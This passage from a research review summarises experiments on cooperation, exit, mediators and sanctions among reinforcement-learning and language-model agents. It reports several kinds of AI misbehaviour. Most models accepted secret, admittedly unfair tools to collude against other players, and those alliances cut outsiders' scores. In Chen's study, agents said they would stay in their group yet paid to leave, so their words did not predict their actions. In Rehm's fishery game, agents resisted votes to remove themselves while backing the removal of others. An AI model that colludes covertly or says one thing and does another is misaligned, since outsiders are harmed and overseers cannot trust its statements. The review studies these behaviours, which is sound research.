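This order of events may not hold in larger populations. With only two agents, an agent cannot leave a defector for a better partner. Disconnecting also gives a payoff no higher than mutual defection, whereas abstaining in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma gives a higher one. In the larger populations studied by Anastassacos and colleagues and by Leung and Turrini, cooperation developed without any agents programmed to cooperate.

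### Learning to delegate

In theory, a mediator can make delegation an equilibrium by threatening to punish agents that don't delegate. But agents that learn by trial and error may never reach that equilibrium. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* compares a punishing mediator with a Pareto mediator, which acts only in ways that leave none of the agents that delegate to it worse off. Two learning agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples stop growing unless someone cleans a river. At the start of each episode, each agent could delegate all its moves to the mediator.

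The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator 100% of the time and never learned to delegate to the punishing one. Early in training, an agent that delegates is usually the only one doing so. The punishing mediator then uses that agent to harm the other, and both receive little reward. The Pareto mediator instead lets both agents follow their own policies when only one delegates, so the delegating agent loses no reward by trying it.

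The right to decline also protects agents from a mediator that misjudges what they want. In a simulation of restaurant bookings based on Yelp reviews, the mediator had only the agents' predicted ratings. When private tastes mattered more than these ratings, the voluntary Pareto mediator achieved much higher total welfare than a planner that assigned every agent a restaurant.

Delegating to a Pareto mediator is guaranteed to be at least as good as acting alone only when there are two agents. Suppose three agents play a public goods game in which contributions are doubled, so each unit contributed returns two thirds of a unit to each agent. If two agents delegate and the mediator contributes for both, they each gain 1/3, while the third keeps its unit and gains 4/3. If the third agent also delegated, it would gain only 1, so it prefers to free-ride.

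*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem by training the mediator alongside the agents. Each agent has the extra move of delegating to the mediator, whose reward is the total reward of the agents that delegate. This was enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a mediator, agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With one, each agent delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate in 98% of cases when both had delegated and in about 1% when only one had.

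For other games, the researchers added two constraints. An agent that delegates should earn at least as much on average as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out should earn no more than it would by delegating. The mediator estimates these payoffs during training. If a delegating agent would earn more by staying out, the mediator gives more weight to that agent's reward. If an agent that stays out would earn less by delegating, the mediator counts that agent's reward against its own.

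In the three-agent game, the second constraint means the mediator should contribute only 75% of the time when it has two clients. This lowers the free-rider's gain from 4/3 to 1, the same as it would get by delegating. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. The table shows average rewards as a share of the reward from full cooperation.

| Public goods game | Reward without constraints | Agents delegating | Reward with constraints | Agents delegating |
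|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, r = 2 | 65% | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| 10 agents, r = 2 | 0.5% | 16% | 83% | 96% |
| 25 agents, r = 5 | 1% | 12% | 82% | 93% |

Free-riding explains the unconstrained result with three agents, where two delegate and one stays out, but not the near-total failure with ten. Contributing benefits the mediator's clients once there are six of them, and six contributors would yield 60% of the full reward. But when agents experiment separately, six rarely delegate at the same time, so they have little chance to discover the benefit.

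The first constraint matters when the mediator could raise the total reward by sacrificing one agent. In one such game, each agent received 1 if both defected and 2 if both cooperated, while sacrificing the second agent gave the first 5 and the second nothing. Without constraints, the mediator chose the sacrifice and the second agent stopped delegating. With the constraints, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%, and both agents delegated at least 98% of the time. The second agent then averaged about 1.2 and the first about 3.2, so the right to refuse left the second agent only slightly better off than it would have been without a mediator.

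The length of the commitment also had a large effect. In a ten-turn version with three agents, each contribution was half of what the agent currently held, so gains could compound. When agents could withdraw from the mediator after every turn, they earned 15% of the full reward without constraints and 48% with them. When they had to delegate for all ten turns or none, they earned 96% without constraints and 99% with them. An agent gains by free-riding for a single turn, but if it stays out for all ten turns while the other two contribute, its initial 1 unit grows to about 16, compared with about 58 if all three contribute throughout.

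### How these simulations differ from tests of language models

Reinforcement-learning agents start with no knowledge of the game, so researchers can trace what they learn to the payoffs, the available information and the learning rule. A language model was probably trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Tit for Tat, and may cooperate for that reason whether or not it can leave. Researchers also cannot easily remove a language model's tendency to cooperate while keeping its skill at choosing partners, whereas Ueshima and colleagues could fix one of these behaviours in their agents and let the other develop.

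The simulated agents learn through thousands of episodes of exploitation, which a firm would be unlikely to let its own agent go through. A language-model agent starts with habits from its training and instructions from its operator, and it may make only a few deals with any one partner. Unlike the simulated agents, it can also warn a partner that it will leave, explain a defection or propose a mediator. Leaving carries no fee in any of these simulations, and agents that leave in Leung and Turrini's set-up always get a partner for the next round. The simulations therefore omit what an agent loses while searching for a new partner, which determined whether defectors won in Aktipis's model.

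## Experiments in which language-model agents can decline or leave

An option to leave could matter a lot to some language models and hardly at all to others, because they cooperate at very different rates in social dilemmas. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that no player could leave. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas. Part of the gap between the two models may come from their opponents, since Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models.

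Updates can change a model's behaviour substantially. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. The results of an exit experiment on one version may therefore be of little use for predicting how the next will behave.

Affonso's games usually lasted ten rounds, and the players knew it. Play in the last round suggests how an agent might act just before leaving, because in both cases its partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, so an agent like it might cooperate until it decided to leave and then defect before going.

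The models also differ in how they respond to a partner's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, so it could protect itself without leaving. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection. A partner can't improve GPT-5 Nano's behaviour by retaliating, and would have to leave to do better than mutual defection.

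Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. Four of the five always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. They also varied the probability that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. In theoretical models of leaving, this probability largely determines whether cooperation is worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the probability rose, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change their strategies. These two might not adjust if partners began to leave more often, either.

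Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt had a larger effect. When Pal and colleagues did this, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost every time. Even without such a sentence, results for the same model can differ between experiments. In Pal's main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B nearly always cooperated after its partner had cooperated. In Affonso's, it did so only 14.3% of the time, and it cooperated somewhat more often after a defection. The experiments used different prompts and settings, and Affonso's players knew which round was the last.

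### No direct test of abstaining

No published experiment appears to have given language-model agents the standard Optional Prisoner's Dilemma, or compared the same dilemma with and without a way to leave. Tewolde and colleagues compared play with and without other mechanisms, including mediators and contracts.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) studies the option to decline in a theoretical model. Each person chooses an AI to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them, sees which AI the other person chose, and can then decline the match. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses a moral AI and declines to play against anyone who didn't, so everyone gets the payoff for mutual cooperation. In other equilibria, people's cooperative preferences still die out. The cooperative equilibrium also requires people to know which AI they are facing, so an operator that could swap its agent after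 the other side had accepted would undermine it.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports the experiment closest to abstention. A language model played three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose which plan to offer, and all three voted. If any voted no, every group received a fallback payoff, just as both players get L when either abstains.

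The agents used this power sensibly. In games with Qwen3-Next-80B, they approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. On each of the 83 offers that would have cost one group points, that group's representative voted no. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 came at one group's expense. When an offer needed all three votes, two passed, and both benefited everyone.

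Refusal protected the groups from losses but often left them with only the fallback. Two of the four plans in the Qwen games would have benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan half the time. The proposer offered one in only 6 of 60 games, and in 31 of 60 when it could see how many groups gained under each plan. The missed gains came from poor offers, which the voters were right to reject. However, these agents voted on a complete plan, and nobody could accept it and then defect, whereas a player that enters the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma risks the other player defecting.

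### Matches and links that agents can end

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) comes closest to testing exit from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Six agents, all running on the same small open model, formed two teams of three. After any round, either player could end the match and move on to its next opponent. Each agent had too few rounds in the tournament to play every match to its full length, so each round played with a defector left one fewer for a more cooperative opponent.

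The tournament took three forms. In one, agents played everyone and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, they played only the opposing team and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, they played everyone for both personal and team scores. The table shows how often agents cooperated, with the rate for the first round of a match in brackets.

| Model | Personal score | Team score | Both |
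|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14b | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Tonini and Galke tested whether rivalry between teams makes agents more cooperative when they also interact repeatedly. It did for Qwen3 and Phi4, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. But agents could leave in all three forms of the tournament, so the differences in the table don't measure the effect of leaving. The paper also doesn't report how often agents left.

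The low rates in the first column don't show that exit failed, either, because those agents were told to aim for the highest personal score, and a similar instruction was enough to make three of Pal's five models defect. Cogito cooperated most but did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its cooperation may not have been a deliberate strategy.

The tournament gave agents little reason to try hit-and-run defection, because partners were scarce. An agent that defected once against each of its five opponents and then left would earn at most 25 points, while nine rounds of mutual cooperation with a single partner would earn it 27. A marketplace with thousands of potential partners would remove that limit.

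It is also not entirely clear what the agents gained by leaving a defector, because the paper gives two sets of payoffs. Its payoff table gives each player 0 for mutual defection and a lone cooperator −1, while the prompt it prints gives 1 and 0. Both versions are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but an agent that stays and defects against a defector earns a point per round under the prompt's payoffs and nothing under the table's.

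*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents could drop individual partners and keep the rest. The game resembles one that Rand, Arbesman and Christakis ran with people. Eight agents played 16 rounds, and in each round an agent could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour $0.10. After each round, agents got chances to drop a neighbour or add a new one.

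When four small open models shared a network, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi3 between 28% and 37%, depending on how the links were arranged at the start. The risk of losing partners evidently didn't make Phi3 cooperate most of the time. It is unknown whether that risk had any effect, because this experiment, unlike the one with people, had no version with fixed links.

The instructions again had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth and, unexpectedly, 89% when told to maximise their own. The agents may have worked out that generous players keep their partners, or these small models may have misjudged their own interests. It is hard to tell which, because the experiment had no fixed-link condition for comparison.

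An agent that leaves usually has to deal with strangers next, and people cooperate much less with strangers. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models' rates barely changed. Gemma's had the largest drop, from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. If strangers are as cooperative as an old partner, a victim loses little by leaving. An exploiter also loses little, which is why Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's agents had to make new partners wait for cooperation.

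Agents may also stay put out of habit. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) simulated agents who could go to a bar that was unpleasant when crowded. Those who had spent longer inside were less likely to leave once it filled up.

### Paying to leave a group

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) placed agents in groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. Agents had to give up 3 of their 10 points to leave, whereas the agents in the experiments described above could leave without a fee.

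Chen then added five scripted rounds to each agent's log. In the control version, the rounds were uneventful. In another version, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. In a third, a rival group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. The table shows how many agents then paid to switch teams in societies with three teams, across 15 OpenAI models.

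| Scripted events | Agents that paid to leave |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0% on 13 of the 15 models |
| Mistreatment by the agent's own group | 92–100% on 14 of the 15 models |
| Mistreatment by a rival group | 100% on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra; 30–72% on o3, o4-mini and the main GPT-5 models |

Agents' statements were a poor predictor of their actions. When a rival group was to blame, no agent running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said it would leave, but all of them paid to leave. Between 82% and 100% of the agents that left joined the neutral third team. In societies with only two teams, leaving would have meant joining the persecutors, and almost no agent said it would do that. An operator that surveyed its agents would have concluded that they were loyal, even though some only lacked a neutral team to join.

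In the models of leaving, an exit fee helps cooperation by making it unprofitable to defect and then leave. Chen tested a fee at only one price, and only on agents that had done nothing wrong. The fee didn't stop victims from leaving, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to charge for exit without trapping them. But the experiment can't show whether a fee would stop exploiters, or how high it could go before victims stayed.

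Many agents also gave less after their own group mistreated them. In the final decisions, agents on most models kept less than 3 of their 10 points after ten ordinary rounds, but agents on 13 of the 15 models kept 8 or 9 after mistreatment. Agents on 12 models gave far less even to members who had taken no part in the mistreatment. The agents didn't give the points to a neutral team instead. Only the smallest models kept giving to a group that they said they wanted to leave.

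So a group can lose a member's contributions well before the member leaves. If agents behaved this way in a public goods game, banning exit would keep the victims in the group without making them contribute. But Chen's game isn't a social dilemma. Each point given away is worth one point to whoever receives it, so giving transfers points without creating any, and the results can't show whether exit raises or lowers total welfare.

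The scripted histories are another reason for caution. They let Chen show every agent the same kind of mistreatment, but an agent in a live game might have retaliated or left after the first incident. Some scripts also describe events that the model would be unlikely to produce. GPT-6 Astra divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 live replies, so a real society of Astra agents would probably never have seen the persecution that led them all to pay to leave.

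### Free offers, invitations and repair

Agents were far less likely to leave their group for a richer one than to leave because of mistreatment. In another of Chen's experiments, three groups started with about 105, 55 and 5 points per member. After ten rounds, every agent received an offer to change groups for free and keep its points. Out of 2,304 offers, agents on eight of the 15 models accepted none, and agents on six more accepted at most 10%. Among the poorest agents, no more than 8% moved to a richer group. Those who stayed typically explained that their group had supported them.

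Staying may have reflected good judgement as well as loyalty. On 11 models, agents gave about 9 points to an established member of their group and about 1 to a newcomer. An agent that moved would have started again as a stranger, much like an agent that has to go through a new waiting period. Nobody punished the agents that left, so the only disadvantage of moving was losing an established position.

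Agents were much more likely to accept an invitation than an open offer, at least on weaker models. When the richest other group invited them, 100% of GPT-4o mini agents and 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted, as did about half of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1 agents. At most 3% accepted on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and o3. Chen repeated this test on three Claude models, and no more than 2% accepted. A group of exploiters could use invitations to draw cooperators out of a group that treats them well, and how susceptible an agent is would depend heavily on its model.

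Chen also tested three ways to repair the damage after an agent's own group had mistreated it: the two culprits apologised, they returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The table shows, on a scale from −6 to +6, how strongly agents identified with their own group compared with the other one 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended.

| Model | No repair | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
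|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| o4-mini | +0.5 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +3.4 |

A reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. Giving also recovered most after a reprimand, less after the culprits returned the points and least after an apology. With GPT-5.6 Terra, agents gave their own group 9.3 points more than the other group after a reprimand, 6.9 more after the points were returned, 6.1 more after an apology and 2.3 more without any repair. On the stronger models, agents still gave the culprits almost nothing, whatever the culprits or the group had done.

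Chen's explanation is that agents copy and respond to what they see a group do. A reprimand shows the victim that the group as a whole doesn't accept the behaviour, while an apology concerns only the two culprits. In other tests, agents favoured whichever group they had seen their own group favour, whether that was their own or the other one. If a reprimand keeps victims contributing, a group might need fewer costly fines. But Chen measured the reprimand's effect on attachment and giving, and didn't report whether fewer victims then paid to leave.

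Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of shared history on favouritism in GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted under every wording in the nine strongest models. The exact shares of agents that leave could be just as sensitive to wording, particularly in small models.

### Removing a member

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents could vote to make someone leave. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. They could write laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units per round without further depletion, enough for four of the five agents.

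In this situation, an agent that leaves contributes to the group, because it bears the whole loss while everyone who stays gets more fish. An agent that stays and waits for another to leave is free-riding. As one might expect, the agents often proposed laws to remove members and then voted those laws down. Laws whose preview named who would go passed only 1.6% of the time.

Rehm tested who would accept removal by having agents from eight models vote on a fixed law. They voted for their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% when there were just enough, and 34% when the lake couldn't feed everyone. In that last case, adding a sentence about duty to the community raised the rate to 91%, and adding one telling agents to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. Because a single sentence could change the rate this much, the 34% is weak evidence of any stable willingness to leave.

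Agents were more willing to remove others than themselves. During the actual games, agents on Qwen 3.5 122B supported their own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% when it named them. In seven of the eight models, agents who wrote proposals were less willing to support a removal that named themselves. The identity of the agent to be removed mattered much less when the ballot didn't state it. In a separate test, a law that immediately removed a named agent won 8.3% of votes, while the same law with the removal postponed and nobody named won 54.7%.

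These votes concern scarcity, and the agents up for removal hadn't necessarily overfished, so the votes don't show how readily a group would expel a free-rider. One result suggests that the grounds for removal affect how agents vote. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when the prompt said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. It fell by only 10 points when voters were told that the removed agent would die.

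### Choosing partners and refusing them

Letting agents choose their partners protects cooperation only if they choose cooperators. In the simulations by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents learned to do this from each other's past moves. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents short personality descriptions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task, was told that six possible partners had the same abilities, and picked one.

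Agents without an assigned personality chose the conscientious partner in 103 of 150 trials, the open and imaginative one in 33, and the anxious, vigilant one in 14. In another 225 trials, the choosing agents had assigned personalities, and they picked a partner like themselves only 11% of the time, less often than chance would predict. No agent in any of the 375 trials chose the partner described as warm, cooperative and accommodating.

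The agents might not avoid cooperators in a social dilemma, because these tasks, such as planning a market entry or diagnosing a software fault, gave no partner a way to gain by cheating. The description of the cooperative partner also warned that it was reluctant to voice disagreement, which is a drawback in someone checking a plan. But the choices do show how much a few sentences can sway an agent that has no record of its partners' behavior. In Myagkov and Orbell's experiments, people misjudged partners by their appearance and manner. Agents that exchange only text could similarly misjudge a partner by its profile, since a defector can write anything in its own.

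All of Wang's agents ran on one model, so another model might respond to the profiles differently. Agents in Tonini and Galke's tournaments also never had to decide whether to leave a partner built on a different model. In a mixed marketplace, a Claude agent might meet GPT-5 Nano and then a copy of itself, and a right to leave would let it choose among more varied partners.

Refusing a partner can also protect agents that aren't part of the deal. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a tool, either a private communication channel or secret strategic hints, to use with one partner against two other players. They told agents that the tool was secret and unfair. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

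Ten of the twelve models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and all the Llama and Mistral models, accepted the secret hints at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Claude's refusals also blocked alliances for models that had accepted. GPT-4.1 always accepted, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, so only 3% of its offers led to an active alliance. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 5%.

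Outsiders had a good deal to lose from the alliances, judging by separate games in which Zeng and Rudzicz let four small open models form them. In a bluffing game, the scores of alliance members with a private channel rose from about 10 points per game to 32, partly because they stopped challenging each other's bluffs. In Cleanup, the game about apples and a polluted river, outsiders' scores almost stopped growing once an alliance had formed. Claude didn't play in these games, so the benefit of its refusals is inferred from how outsiders fared when no model refused.

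Two agents can thus cooperate at the expense of everyone else, and then a right to decline is valuable because it prevents cooperation. How well it protects others depends on how the offer is worded, and someone recruiting agents for a real conspiracy would have no reason to call it unfair. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

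## Experiments in which language-model agents choose a third party or an institution

In theory, delegating is at least as good as defecting if the mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates. Tewolde and colleagues were the first to test this with language models. Their agents had to design the mediator and agree on one before anyone could delegate, which made the task harder than it is in theory. Their benchmark, CoopEval, also tests contracts, repeated play and reputation, so third parties can be compared with other ways of supporting cooperation.

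The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, and the player who named it takes 2 more points from the other.

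### Proposing, voting and delegating

Each agent first proposed a mediator, defined by a rule that gave the mediator's move for every possible number of delegators. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes won. Finally, each agent saw the winning rule and either delegated or played for itself. An agent could refuse the mediator without stopping the others from using it. Contracts went through the same steps, but a contract attached a payment to each move and took effect only if every player signed.

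Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation in principle. Their theorem applies to any game with an equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other outcome, as mutual defection does. With a mediator or a contract, the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can achieve the same if the players are likely enough to play again. Reputation also requires that players see enough of each other's history. The resulting equilibria are "subgame perfect", meaning they don't rely on threats that a player would rather not carry out.

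The proof extends the mediator's rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma to other games. The mediator plays the better outcome if everyone delegates and the old equilibrium otherwise. Under a contract, each player who cooperates collects a payment from every other player. Suppose the payment is 2 in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. Whatever the other player does, a cooperator then ends with 2 and a defector with 1. Both therefore cooperate, and their payments cancel out. As with mediators, everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, because the players can all reject the contract.

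### How much each mechanism helped

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
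| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

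Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The instruction to maximise points was probably part of the reason, since a similar sentence made three of Pal's five models defect. GPT-4o contributed about a fifth of the time in CoopEval's public goods game. In a public goods game described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), it cooperated 99.7% of the time, although it gave only about half its tokens on average. CoopEval's low cooperation rates without a mechanism therefore show how these models play when told to be selfish, which is also when a mediator can raise cooperation the most.

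Mediators did worst in the public goods game, the only game with three players. The mediator has to contribute nothing unless all three players delegate, because otherwise one player could free-ride on the two who did. If a single agent fails to delegate, the other two therefore lose their gains from cooperating.

Universal delegation was an equilibrium under most of the proposed mediators. The rate was 80–89% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, and about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of the latter games, as did Qwen's in the Traveler's Dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game. A mediator can fail by cooperating no matter how many agents delegate, as a mediator in one of the paper's sample prompts does.

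Bad proposals did limited harm because the agents needed only one good proposal and could vote for it. In most settings, at least one proposal won approval from every player 70–90% of the time.

In the simulated selection without a mechanism, cooperative models earned less than the others and lost users. With a mediator, the models that delegated reliably earned more, and the population reached full cooperation. The simulation only reuses payoffs from the recorded games, so it shows which of the six models users would choose, not how any model would change with experience. The mediators also charged no fee and always followed their rules, so the experiment doesn't test the problems that fees and mistakes cause in theory.

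### The cost of failing to delegate

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not delegate to the winning mediator, and they earned the least. On the 0-to-1 scale, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while the other four models averaged between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but still gave other moves some probability in order to "stay unpredictable". A mediator with a published rule does not gain from guessing a player's move, so being unpredictable does not help against it.

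Suppose an agent delegates half the time and otherwise tosses a coin between cooperating and defecting, while its partner always delegates to a well-designed mediator. The agent gets 2 when it delegates. When it doesn't, the mediator defects against it, so it gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. It averages 1.25, close to the 1.31 that GPT-4o averaged in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its partner still averages 2, because the 3 it gets when the agent cooperates without delegating offsets the 1 it gets when the agent defects. At least with two players, the whole loss from failing to delegate therefore falls on the agent that didn't delegate.

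Contracts were easier for weak models to use than mediators. Players accepted the winning contract even more often than they approved proposals, and the best move afterwards was usually obvious. This explains why contracts did better than mediators at first but no better once selection had removed the weaker models.

A right to refuse a contract didn't always protect the agents that had it. Claude could have cancelled any contract in the public goods game by not signing, yet it averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if every agent had defected. Its results varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared once models that still defected had lost users.

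### Records and changing partners

An agent that often changes partners can't rely on repeated play with any one of them, but it still has a reason to cooperate if strangers treat it according to its record. In CoopEval's reputation tests, each agent played a new random partner in every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. In one version, it also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done. Average payoffs were about half those in the tests with a fixed partner, or less, although the chance of another round was 80% in both.

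The agents punished bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. If this held in a marketplace, operators would have reason to discard even a good record and start again under a new name, which would worsen the problem of easily replaced pseudonyms. It may not hold there, because agents without records appeared only in the first round, when everyone was new. A newcomer to an established market might face more suspicion.

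More information and a longer future didn't help either. Average payoffs were slightly lower when agents also saw the records of their partners' earlier partners, which should have let them distinguish a defector from an agent that had only punished one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners' own records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a longer future in theory makes a good record more valuable.

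These results suggest that marketplaces may not be able to rely on records to restrain agents that leave. They don't measure the effect of leaving, because the experimenters assigned partners and agents couldn't refuse them. In the reinforcement-learning simulations, by contrast, agents used records to choose partners, and cooperators benefited because other agents chose them.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

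Mediators and contracts prevent defection, but agents can also join a group whose members punish it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which most people eventually moved to such a group.

Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a fine cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. Agents kept the tokens they didn't spend, so each earned 52 per round under full cooperation and 40 if nobody contributed.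 Unlike in CoopEval, the prompts didn't give the agents a goal.

The first four models in the table are conventional, and the rest are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Agents | Average contribution (of 20) | Avoided sanctions | Free-riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 7% in the final rounds | – | – |
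| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.4% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 2% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 2% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 57% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 52% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 72% | 69% | 39.8 |

The figure for people covers only the final rounds, while the figures for the models cover the whole game. Only about a third of the people chose sanctions at first, so their average over the whole game would show much more avoidance of sanctions. Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o must have chosen sanctions almost from the beginning. These models seem to have preferred the group with sanctions before they had experience of either group, whereas people learned from experience that it paid better.

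Four of the five reasoning set-ups avoided sanctions in a substantial share of rounds. o1-mini's explanations suggest that it wasn't always trying to free-ride. When choosing a group, it mentioned avoiding risk 37% of the time, avoiding complexity 27% and free-riding 20%. The models that cooperated most mentioned these reasons 6%, 0.4% and 3% of the time. Such explanations may be unreliable, since Chen's agents paid to leave groups they had said they would stay in.

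Agents that joined the group with sanctions did not necessarily contribute much. o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined it but contributed only 11 tokens, while GPT-4o mini avoided it 41% of the time and contributed 15. The experiment had no version where agents could not choose their group, so it can't show whether the choice raised or lowered contributions.

Sanctions could be expensive. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a fine destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the agent that pays for it and 3 from its target. Without fines, o3-mini's agents at high reasoning would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round from the same contributions. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. This result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run. People gave about five fines for every three rewards, whereas every model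 gave more rewards than fines.

Each group shared only its own pot, so agents that chose the group without fines could not exploit the contributors in the group with fines.

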